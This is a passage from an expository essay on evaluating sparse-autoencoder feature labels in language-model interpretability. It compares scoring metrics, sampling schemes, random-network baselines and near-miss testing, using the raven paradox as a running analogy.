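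This effect can be large. Suppose the activation alternates between 6 and 10 in the top passages and is zero in the random ones. A model that predicts the same value for every token in the top passages, and zero elsewhere, gets a correlation of 0.94 even though it explains none of the variation within each passage. The random passages raise the score simply because the activation there is zero, and almost any description of the top passages' general topic would have gained as much from them.

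### How much credit a correct silence earns

The scoring formula matters as well as the choice of passages. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues bring 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework. Each method compares a list of the feature's activations on every input with a list of whether the label fits each input. The methods differ in where the labels come from and in the formula, or *metric*, that compares the lists. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics.

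The table shows how five labels would score on four of the metrics for an ideal feature that fires on all 1,000 Korean inputs in a million and on nothing else. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the label correctly predicts whether the feature fires. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and make the feature fire, divided by the number that do either.

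| Label for the feature | Accuracy | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random half of the Korean inputs | 99.95% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Korean, plus 1,000 other inputs | 99.90% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Fires on nothing | 99.90% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Japanese | 99.80% | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

Under accuracy, a label that is wrong about every single firing still gets 99.8%. F1 and IoU separate the labels clearly because their formulas leave out correct silences:

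$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{missed cases} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{missed cases} + \text{false alarms}}$$

F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank labels in the same order.

Correlation includes correct silences, but adding more of them has less effect as their number grows. When the concept and the firings are both rare, the correlation between their yes-or-no lists is close to the square root of coverage times exclusivity. Another million correct silences, on cake recipes for example, would barely change it.

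These formulas correspond to different answers to the raven paradox. Accuracy counts a silent recipe as an instance of "All inputs are matched", with the same weight as a hit. F1 and IoU treat it as neutral, as Nicod did with the white shoe. Inputs without the concept still matter under F1 because any of them could produce a false alarm, and a researcher who never runs them can't count the false alarms.

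### The tests that most metrics fail

Oikarinen and colleagues used two sanity checks to compare the metrics. In the *missing-labels test*, they started with the right label for a neuron and removed it from a random half of the inputs it fits. This imitates a label that is too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, they added the label to randomly chosen inputs until twice as many inputs had it, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. They counted the share of neurons whose score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

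They ran the checks in eight settings, which included image and language models, neurons in hidden and final layers, and linear probes (simple classifiers that read a concept from a layer's activations). They also simulated ideal neurons that fire at many rates. To pass, a metric had to register the drop for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

In a further comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct label is known in advance, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one, and random scores would give a result near 0.

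| Metric | Drop detected when half the labels go | Drop detected when labels double | Verdict | Finding known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes | 0.81 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline | 0.80 |
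| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline | 0.69 |
| Exclusivity rate | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails | 0.66 |
| Coverage rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails | 0.80 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails | 0.81 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails | 0.76 |
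| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails | 0.72 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails | 0.09 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails | 0.34 |

The percentages come from real neurons, and the verdicts also take the simulated ones into account. Some of the names need explaining:

- *Cosine similarity* is like correlation, but without first subtracting each list's average. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can therefore change it a lot.
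- *AUC* is the chance that the label fits a random firing input better than a random silent one, with ties counting as half.
- *AUPRC* summarises how coverage and exclusivity trade off as the cut-off for applying the label varies.
- *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracy on firing inputs and the accuracy on silent ones.
- *Mean activation difference* compares the average activation on inputs with the label and inputs without it.
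- *WPMI*, weighted pointwise mutual information, rewards a label for fitting the firings and penalises it for being common.
- The *inverse* versions swap the roles of the activations and the labels.

The exclusivity rate scores zero in the extra-labels test because adding the label to more inputs can never reduce the share of firings that fit it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most existing evaluations have the same weakness, because they check only top examples, and uses correlation instead.

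The failures of AUC and balanced accuracy are more surprising, because people often recommend these metrics for rare events. A label like "fires on nothing" gets only 0.5 on either, but neither metric penalises a broad label enough. If the label for the ideal Korean feature also fits 1,000 silent inputs, it is wrong about one in 999 silent inputs, so the AUC drops only from 1 to 0.9995. But there are so many silent inputs that even this small error rate makes half of the inputs that fit the label silent ones.

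The simulated neurons show that rare firing causes the failures. When a neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except the exclusivity rate passed the extra-labels test. As firing became rarer, the score difference between the right label and the doubled one shrank towards zero for the metrics that fail. Most sparse autoencoder features fire on far fewer than 10% of tokens, so the choice of metric matters most for them.

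Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. Doubling a label is a crude mistake, and a metric that detects it can still be of little use for distinguishing two plausible labels. The extra inputs are also random, while a real label that is too broad usually covers related things. In a separate check, the researchers used real broader categories instead, such as a class that includes the correct one, and found essentially the same results.

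### Why silence swamps accuracy and Spearman correlation

Accuracy and ordinary Spearman correlation do badly on both tests because inputs that are silent and lack the concept largely determine the score. In the table of labels for the Korean feature, for example, removing half of the labels creates 500 mismatches in a million inputs, which lowers accuracy by 0.0005, below the threshold of 0.001.

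Ranking causes the trouble with Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank from lowest to highest and then calculates an ordinary correlation. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so silent inputs usually have slightly different activations, and their ranks spread over almost the entire scale. If a neuron fires on 1,000 inputs in a million, the silent inputs have ranks 1 to 999,000, and the firings have only the last 1,000. A firing with an activation of 50 may rank only one place above a firing with an activation of 5.

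Even a perfect label for such a neuron would get a Spearman correlation of only about 0.05. A label unrelated to the firings can beat that purely because of tiny differences among silent inputs. For example, a label that fits half of all inputs would score higher if those inputs ranked, on average, just over 3% of the scale above the others. This explains how Spearman correlation could score 0.09 at finding known labels, while ordinary correlation scored 0.88.

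The problem is less severe for features that are exactly zero on silent inputs, as many sparse autoencoder features are. If the program gives all tied inputs the same average rank, Spearman correlation comes close to ordinary correlation. This matters for Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, who both used Spearman correlation for sparse autoencoder features. But they combined it with top-and-random sampling, which has a separate weakness.

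### The same formula on a skewed sample

Ordinary correlation passes both sanity checks when calculated over all inputs or a uniform random sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, it failed the extra-labels test. Its score for finding known labels also fell from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 for the exclusivity rate alone.

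The arithmetic is the same as for "2000 and 2001". Suppose the right label fits one input in 1,000, and someone broadens it to cover an equal number of other random inputs. The chance that a sample of 25 random test inputs includes any of these extra inputs is about 2.5%. Otherwise, the broader label gets exactly the same score as the right one. The formula can penalise a label for covering the extra inputs, but only when the sample includes one.

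Oversampling inputs on which the neuron or feature fires does no harm if the researcher corrects for it with weights. Without that correction, a high correlation means roughly that the label fits the top examples, which a reader could have learned from those examples alone.

### How "it never fires" scores 71%

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) offers eight evaluations for comparing sparse autoencoders. One is an automated interpretability score that uses *detection*, a simpler task than predicting activations token by token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had proposed this task. A language model receives an explanation of a feature and a shuffled set of passages, and predicts which passages would make the feature fire.

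For each feature, the SAEBench test set contains 14 passages of 128 tokens:

- 10 random passages
- 2 passages with the highest activations
- 2 passages drawn with a probability that depends on their activation

GPT-4o-mini judges whether the feature fires on each passage, and the score is its accuracy. Suppose the feature is silent on all ten random passages and fires on the other four. A judge that always answers "it doesn't fire" would be right on ten of the 14 passages and score 71%, while one that always answers "it fires" would score 29%. The first judge's F1 score on the same passages would be zero.

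The 71% figure depends on the random passages being silent. Each passage has 128 tokens, and a feature counts as firing in a passage if it fires on any of them. In an autoencoder with 65,000 features and 100 active per token, the average feature would fire in about 18% of passages if its firings were spread evenly. "It never fires" would then score about 59%. For a feature as rare as the one for Korean text, the assumption of silence holds about 99% of the time.

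An explainer is unlikely to write "it never fires", since it receives only passages on which the feature fires. The calculation is useful because it gives a baseline for comparing scores. A judge can score as high as 86% by rejecting all ten random passages and recognising only two of the four active ones.

The sample also hides the other errors. If the feature that fires on 10% of Korean text and nothing else is labelled "Korean", a judge that recognises Korean perfectly will get all four active passages right. It will make a mistake only if the ten random passages include Korean text on which the feature is silent, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. So the label would score 100% more than 99% of the time, even though it is wrong about 90% of Korean text. The feature that fires on 90% of Korean text and half of Japanese text would score lower with the same label. If it fires as strongly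 on Japanese as on Korean, the label is wrong for about 1.4 of the four active passages on average and scores about 90%.

Karvonen and colleagues average the score over 1,000 features to compare whole autoencoders, and a shared starting point of 71% matters less in that comparison. If two autoencoders have equally rare features, the one with the higher average probably has better labels for its firings. But a single feature's score is not the probability that its label is right.

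### High scores for untrained networks and frozen features

A score can also be high for a feature that reflects nothing the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some networks had Pythia's initial weights from before training, and others had their trained weights replaced with random numbers of about the same size. As a control, they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated token produced a different input each time.

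They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a task called *fuzzing*, in which a language model sees a passage with certain tokens marked and judges whether the explanation fits them. They measured AUC, so the explanation "it never fires" would score no better than chance. For the largest model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a single-layer model.

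The reason seems to be that even a random network preserves the identity of each input token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's strongest activations were spread across tokens. In the random networks, features tended to fire on one token or a few. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in the trained network.

This result undermines the step from "this label fits" to "the network learned this concept in training". The labels themselves can still be correct. If a feature in a random network fires on the word "the" and on nothing else, then "fires on the word 'the'" is a true detector claim and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those from a randomised network, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones.

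Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The decoder holds a direction for each feature, which it uses to rebuild the activations. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but only to within about 37 degrees of its random starting value.
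- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what makes a feature fire stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description for each of 200 features from an ordinary autoencoder and 200 from a soft-frozen one, using up to 15 top passages per feature. For each feature, it then judged 50 passages on which the feature fired, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones on which it was silent. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

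On this test set, the label "it never fires" would score only 50%, so an excess of silent passages doesn't explain the high scores. But a balanced test set makes it hard to tell from a score how well a label fits ordinary text. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of the firing passages and 90% of the silent ones, and the feature fires on one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The judge would apply the label to about 101 of those 1,000 passages, and the feature would fire on fewer than 1% of the 101. If the judge instead made all its mistakes on firing passages, it would never apply the label to a silent one, and the coverage rate could be 100%. Accuracy on the test set is 0.90 in both cases, so a report should give the error rates on firing and silent passages separately.

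The similar scores for the soft-frozen version are also weaker evidence against autoencoders than they may seem. A detector claim is about when a feature fires, and the encoder in that version was free to learn this, so it may have found interpretable firing patterns even though the decoder's directions stayed close to random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore distinguishes learned firing patterns from mostly random ones, but it is little evidence of whether the decoder's directions mean anything. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

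Their test, like SAEBench, used random silent passages. A judge can reject most of these because their general topic is wrong, so a label can score 0.90 without being tested on the silent inputs that most resemble the concept.

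## Near misses: silence where a rival claim predicts firing

The natural way to find out whether the Korean-text feature also fires on Japanese is to run it on Japanese text. A Japanese page is a *near miss* for this feature. It doesn't contain the concept, and a researcher picks it because a rival claim predicts that the feature will fire on it.

### What a Japanese page is worth

A feature that fires only on Korean text is certain to be silent on a Japanese page, while one that also fires on half of all Japanese text has a one-half chance of silence. The likelihood ratio is 2, so each silent page halves the odds of the rival claim. Five silent pages give a ratio of $2^5 = 32$, compared with only 20 from about 5,990 random silent inputs. A ratio of 32 raises confidence in the Korean-only claim from 50% to 97%.

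Six pages known to be Japanese would give a ratio of 64. A random batch contains about six Japanese pages on average, but nobody has checked this one, and it might contain only two or three. That possibility lowers the ratio to 20.

If the rival claim is that the feature fires on a share *s* of some kind of text, then *n* silent inputs of that kind have a ratio of $1/(1-s)^n$. The table applies this to milder versions of the Japanese rival, again assuming that one in 1,000 non-Korean inputs is Japanese.

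| Share of Japanese text on which the rival predicts firing | Exclusivity rate if the rival is true | Silent Japanese inputs for a ratio of 20 | Silent random non-Korean inputs for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 5 | 5,990 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 | about 30,000 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | about 60,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 | about 300,000 |

Choosing Japanese text cuts the work about a thousandfold because Japanese is so rare in the random sample. The reduction would be larger for a rarer kind of text.

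If the feature instead fires on even one Japanese page, the claim that it fires only on Korean is false. If the claim allows firing on 1% of Japanese text, the page still counts against it by 50 to 1.

This weight applies to one rival only. Silence on a Japanese page has a ratio of 1 against the rival that the feature also fires on Chinese. The calculation also assumes that the pages are independent draws from all Japanese text. If "half of Japanese text" means all Japanese news and no Japanese fiction, the feature would be silent on five pages from one novel whichever claim was true, so those pages would not help decide between the claims. A careful tester therefore has to consider whether the feature might fire on some kinds of Japanese text and not others.

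### Ward's arctic ravens

Ward (2022), in *Resolving the Raven Paradox*, bases an answer to the paradox on the choice of kinds. Ward has two objections to the random draws that the standard Bayesian answer relies on.

Scientists don't sample ravens at random. Many species have white variants in the Arctic, so a sensible ornithologist would look for arctic ravens and soon lose interest in British ones. A random sampler who finds a black raven in the Arctic records it as just one more black raven.

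*Stratified sampling* fits this practice better. The researcher divides the population into groups, such as arctic and desert environments, that are each uniform in the relevant respects, and then samples each group at random. This leaves the standard answer to the paradox almost intact, because a black raven from the Arctic is still stronger evidence than a non-black non-raven from there. An earlier draft of *Resolving the Raven Paradox* proves this with two extra assumptions about how a find in one group bears on the others. Given that all the ravens in one group are black, finding one of them must not lower confidence that the ravens elsewhere are black, and finding a white shoe in that group must not raise it.

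Ward's second objection counts against both kinds of sampling. "All ravens are black" covers dead and unborn ravens, which nobody can sample. Future ravens might evolve a different colour, for instance by mimicking a poisonous species. The sampler therefore needs a reason to think living ravens are representative, and the way to get one is to check ravens from every environment that might plausibly affect their colour. Ward argues that once someone has done this and found them all black, random sampling adds nothing.

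The reasoning comes from John Stuart Mill's *method of agreement*. If cases of an effect have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause (or its effect). Black ravens from the Arctic, the desert and everywhere else have in common that they are ravens. This supports the claim that being a raven, or something necessarily connected with it, causes blackness. If that claim is true, all ravens are black.

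Ward proposes listing the factors that might cause an exception and checking each kind of case separately. A kind is narrow enough when the researcher is confident that nothing further could produce exceptions within it. A modest number of cases is then enough to settle the claim for that kind. If no arctic ravens exist, the researcher can take some ravens to the Arctic and see what happens to them. Researchers can also merge kinds as results come in. A chemist who has tested enough sodium halides (sodium chloride, sodium fluoride and so on) can treat them as one kind of sodium salt.

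Ward accepts random sampling where someone can sample the whole population, as in an election poll or a factory inspection. Some claims about features meet this condition. "In this body of text, 95% of the feature's firings are on Korean" describes a fixed population, so a random sample of its firings tests it well. "This feature fires only on Korean" also covers text that nobody has written yet, including whatever users will type next year. Ward's objection is serious for this wider claim, but the remedy is much easier than it is for ravens, because a researcher who needs an unusual input can write it.

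### Whether non-ravens can be ignored

For the coverage claim, the counterparts of arctic ravens are unusual Korean inputs, such as Korean written in Latin letters. For the exclusivity claim, they are non-Korean inputs that resemble Korean text in a way that might make the feature fire.

| What might really make the feature fire | Near miss that tests it |
|---|---|
| East Asian languages in general | a Japanese or Chinese page |
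| Korea as a topic | an English article about Seoul |
| Characters that the tokenizer breaks into raw bytes | text in another rare script |
| A switch away from English | a French sentence on an English page |

But Ward answers the paradox by saying that researchers should ignore non-black non-ravens. He grants that each one might add a tiny amount of support if anyone worked it out, but calls a policy of doing so "a ludicrous expenditure of limited time, attention, and cognitive effort". If this carried over to features, researchers should also ignore every non-Korean input on which the feature doesn't fire, including near misses.

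Ward's dispute with the philosopher Peter Lipton shows why it doesn't carry over to exclusivity. Lipton held that a contrapositive case can be evidence if it closely resembles the positive cases. For example, a flame that turns yellow when someone adds a sodium salt supports the law that sodium salts burn yellow. Ward replies that the flame without the salt counts only against the idea that some broader kind of thing causes yellow burning. The law about sodium salts would still be true if other salts also burned yellow, so Ward considers the broader kind irrelevant.

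The same reply works for coverage. If the feature fires on all East Asian text, it fires on all Korean text, so silence on a Japanese page does not support the coverage claim. However, the claim that the feature fires on East Asian text in general contradicts the exclusivity claim, and silence on Japanese is direct evidence against that rival.

Ward's method still applies here, although his conclusion about non-ravens doesn't. If the exclusivity claim is worded as "All inputs that make the feature fire are Korean", the inputs that make it fire seem to correspond to ravens and the silent inputs to non-ravens. But firing doesn't cause a text to be Korean. The causal claim that entails exclusivity is that only Korean text can make the feature fire, so any exception would be a non-Korean text that makes it fire. Someone looking for possible causes of exceptions would therefore test near misses,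 and would test cake recipes only if they had a reason to think that a recipe might make the feature fire.

### Building near misses from a rival claim

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) built near misses in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Several earlier studies had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. Such solutions contain many words like "wait" and "let", so the obvious rival claim is that the features fire on those words.

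Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted some into non-reasoning text, as three single tokens, two pairs or one run of three. If a feature tracks reasoning, its activation should hardly change.

Activation rose by at least a fifth of a standard deviation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. That threshold is low, and each feature's result was its largest effect from any method of insertion, which raises the count. With a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the figure was 23% to 66% in the 14 combinations that used the three main models. Even on the stricter count, a handful of words explains a good part of what many of these features respond to.

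The other features passed this test, so Ma and colleagues tried further rivals. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to propose a pattern from each feature's strongest examples and write non-reasoning text that fitted it. The model had up to ten rounds to find text that raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text. It also paraphrased reasoning text to try to silence the feature. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

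This refutes the claim that these features fire only on reasoning, but it doesn't show how often they fire on other text in ordinary use. A determined search will find three counterexamples whether a feature's exclusivity rate is 99% or 50%. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, and leave open that many features together might represent reasoning.

### Finding near misses automatically

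Writing inputs to test each rival claim takes thought, and an autoencoder can have millions of features. Some researchers instead search a body of text for inputs that resemble the ones on which a feature fires, but on which it stays silent.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) selected silent passages by meaning. The paper studies how training as a chatbot changes a model, using a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. To test a feature's label, the researchers joined its activating examples into one string and converted the string into a list of numbers with Sentence-BERT, a small model that produces similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then picked the silent passages whose lists were closest to the string's. They call this test "strictly harder" than one with random silent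 passages.

They also tested some features by hand, and a few of these prompts are good near misses. One feature, whose label is about stereotypes and unethical content, had an activation of 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!" and zero on "How to build a bomb?". The zero counts against the rival claim that the feature fires on anything a chatbot should refuse. Another feature, which responds to questions about the model's own experiences, reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so whether the second question is a false alarm depends on the threshold.

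Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used the autoencoder itself to find similar inputs. Features with similar decoder directions make similar contributions to the reconstructed activations. For each feature, they looked for text on which it was silent but a feature with a similar direction fired. If the closest neighbour of the Korean-text feature fires on Japanese, this search will find Japanese pages even if no one thought to test Japanese. The method depends on the decoder's directions being meaningful, and the experiments with partly frozen decoders gave some reason to doubt that they are.

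In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test features without labels. In their *intruder detection* test, a person or a language model reads five short passages and tries to pick out the intruder. The feature fires at about the same strength on four of the passages and is silent on the intruder, which activates other features. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

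Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so the test can run without people. It shows whether a feature has a visible pattern before anyone tries to describe the pattern.

The intruder test is weaker as a source of near misses. In the autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose used, up to 32 features are active on every token, so almost any passage activates other features and can serve as an intruder. If the test used four Korean headlines and a cake recipe, anyone would spot the recipe, whether the feature fires on Korean text, on all East Asian text or on headlines. Spotting the intruder would be more informative if it came from passages that activate a neighbouring feature.

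### How far scores fall

An appendix to Delisle and Tan's paper, which is mainly about a different problem with autoencoders, directly compares random silent inputs with harder ones. They trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of each of eight language models and drew 100 active features at random from each autoencoder. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, wrote a one-sentence label for each feature, using examples that included weak activations as well as the strongest.

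A second model, Mistral-Small-24B, then received only the label and an excerpt of up to 33 tokens, and judged whether the feature fired on the last token. Each feature had up to 50 excerpts on which it fired, 50 random ones on which it was silent, and 50 on which it was silent but a neighbouring feature fired.

The score is *AUROC* (also called AUC), which here measures how reliably the judge ranks firing excerpts above silent ones. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

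| Model | Random silent excerpts | Harder silent excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The score fell for every model, from an average of 0.79 to 0.68. Guessing scores 0.5, so the labels lost about two fifths of their advantage over chance. When the two models swapped roles, the scores again fell for all eight models, from 0.70–0.79 to 0.64–0.71.

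The ranking of the models changed too. Gemma-2-9B had the highest score with random excerpts, but with the harder ones it was level with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Differences of one or two hundredths may be noise, since each figure is an average over only 100 features. But comparing autoencoders on random silent text alone could give a different ranking from comparing them on harder text.

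An overly broad label can score almost perfectly on random silent excerpts but much worse on harder ones. Suppose a feature fires only on Korean but is labelled "Korean or Japanese". A judge who applies the label perfectly gets an AUROC of 0.9995 when the silent excerpts are random, but 0.75 when half of them are Japanese.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

A near miss tests only the rival claim it was chosen to test. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. Suppose someone had seen only its Korean examples and tested it on Japanese, Chinese and English articles about Seoul. They would not have thought to include an HTTP request as a near miss for Korean text. The neuron might have been silent on all the articles, and the label "Korean" would then have looked very secure.

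Ward's method has the same difficulty, because it needs a complete enough list of possible causes. He suggests that Europeans who were sure all swans were white, until they saw black ones in Australia, were too confident that they knew what can affect a swan's colour. He adds that even the most careful researchers may be surprised. We know far less about what makes a feature fire than we do about birds. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the features that passed the test with inserted words still failed against the rivals that Gemini proposed next.

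Automatic searches reduce this problem, since nobody has to name the rival. But each search uses its own measure of similarity. Sentence-BERT would not put an HTTP request close to a Korean poem. A search by decoder direction might find the connection, but only if some neighbouring feature fires on HTTP requests. Random inputs are still useful because they don't depend on anyone's guess about what the feature might respond to.

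### Near misses that contain the concept

In the running example, the feature misses 100 Korean inputs in a million. A search for the silent passages closest in meaning to those where the feature fires could easily return these 100 first, because the text most similar to Korean text is more Korean text. A researcher who assumed that silent passages lack the concept would count these misses as correct silences, and so as evidence for the feature's label.

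A search by decoder direction has the same weakness. Two features with similar directions may divide a concept between them, so that one fires on Korean news and the other on Korean fiction. The harder excerpts for the news feature would then be Korean fiction. If that feature is labeled "Korean", the judge will wrongly predict that it fires on them, and the score will drop. The lower score is justified because the label is too broad, but the feature may still fire only on Korean text.

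Delisle and Tan's lower scores could therefore come from labels that also cover neighbouring concepts, from features that miss part of their own concept, or from a judge that can't make fine distinctions. Someone would have to read the harder excerpts to tell these causes apart, which is feasible for any feature that matters because there are at most 50 per feature.

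## Silence where the concept is present

A white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. Likewise, a single missed case, such as a Korean poem on which the Korean-text feature does not fire, refutes the claim that the feature fires on all Korean text, however many hits came before it.

Most coverage claims allow for some misses, so how strongly a miss counts against one depends on the rival claim. Suppose one claim is that the feature fires on 90% of Korean text, and the rival is that it fires on 50%. Each miss favours the 50% claim by 5 to 1, and each hit favours the 90% claim by 1.8 to 1. If the feature fires on nine out of ten Korean inputs, the results together favour the 90% claim by about 40 to 1.

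### Why activating examples never show a miss

Suppose one feature fires on a random 90% of Korean text, another fires on a random 10%, and neither fires on anything that isn't Korean. A reader who checks 20 firings of each, or every firing, will see only Korean text.

The difference shows up only in how often the features fire, which is 900 times in a million inputs for one and 100 times for the other. We can calculate each feature's coverage rate from these counts if we know that 1,000 of the inputs are Korean. Nobody knows the prevalence of a concept like "harmful request" that precisely, so someone has to collect inputs that contain the concept and run the network on them.

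### Testing a feature on texts like its own examples

An obvious way to get such inputs is to write texts that fit the feature's label. But if the feature is silent on them, the label may be wrong, or the feature may be missing part of its concept. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the label:

1. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 passages on which the feature fired. Ten were the strongest, and the other five came from a draw that favoured higher activations. They cut each passage down to the token on which the feature fired and ten tokens on either side.
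2. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the 15 snippets and wrote ten new texts like them.
3. They ran the new texts through the model. The share on which the feature fired is its *sensitivity*, an estimate of the coverage rate for whatever the 15 snippets have in common.

In early trials they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label, and the feature then fired on fewer of the new texts. They suspect the labels were too general.

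The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The scores came from SAEBench, so for each of the 1,347 features, a judge using the label had been right about at least 13 of 14 passages.

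Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance can't explain the 82. If all 1,347 features really fired on 90% of such texts, only about two of them would fire on five or fewer out of ten. Even ten firings out of ten only put a feature's rate above about 74%.

The new texts might not have contained the concept. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with real examples for a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had not activated the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't approving everything.

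The check used too few texts to rule out a moderate difference in quality, but it makes bad writing an unlikely explanation for most of the misses. However, eight of the features never fired on any new text, and three of them may have stayed silent because the new texts began with the crucial words and gave the feature no context.

Wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. The decline also appeared in seven other sets of autoencoders with different designs, and it remained after correcting for how often features fire.

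These averages leave out most features of the widest autoencoders. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it fired often enough to supply 15 passages and still fired on at least 90% of them after shortening. This filter removed 51% of the features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The filter is sensible because a feature that is silent on its own shortened examples would probably be silent on short new texts too. But the results describe fairly common features that need little context, so they don't show how often the other features miss their concepts.

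### When another feature fires instead

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a cause of some misses, which they named *feature absorption*. They studied features that seem to detect the first letter of a word. One of these fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature that responds to variants of that word fires instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives another example, in which a feature for numbers stops firing on dates and percentages once the autoencoder has separate features for those.

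The language model still has the information that "short" starts with S. The decoder direction of the "short" feature contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S component from its direction before switching it off, the effect disappeared. The coverage claim about the main feature is therefore false, even though the network represents the concept on the input that refutes it.

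This happens because training penalizes total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. An autoencoder that uses one feature for each has a total activation of 2 on the word "short". A single feature that points along the diagonal between them reconstructs the same activations with a total of √2, or about 1.41. Since every "short" also starts with S, the autoencoder can lower its penalty each time by using the diagonal feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature silent.

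Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. They then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever both were present. It missed a fifth of the inputs containing its concept but still had no false alarms, so checking only the inputs where it fired would have shown nothing wrong.

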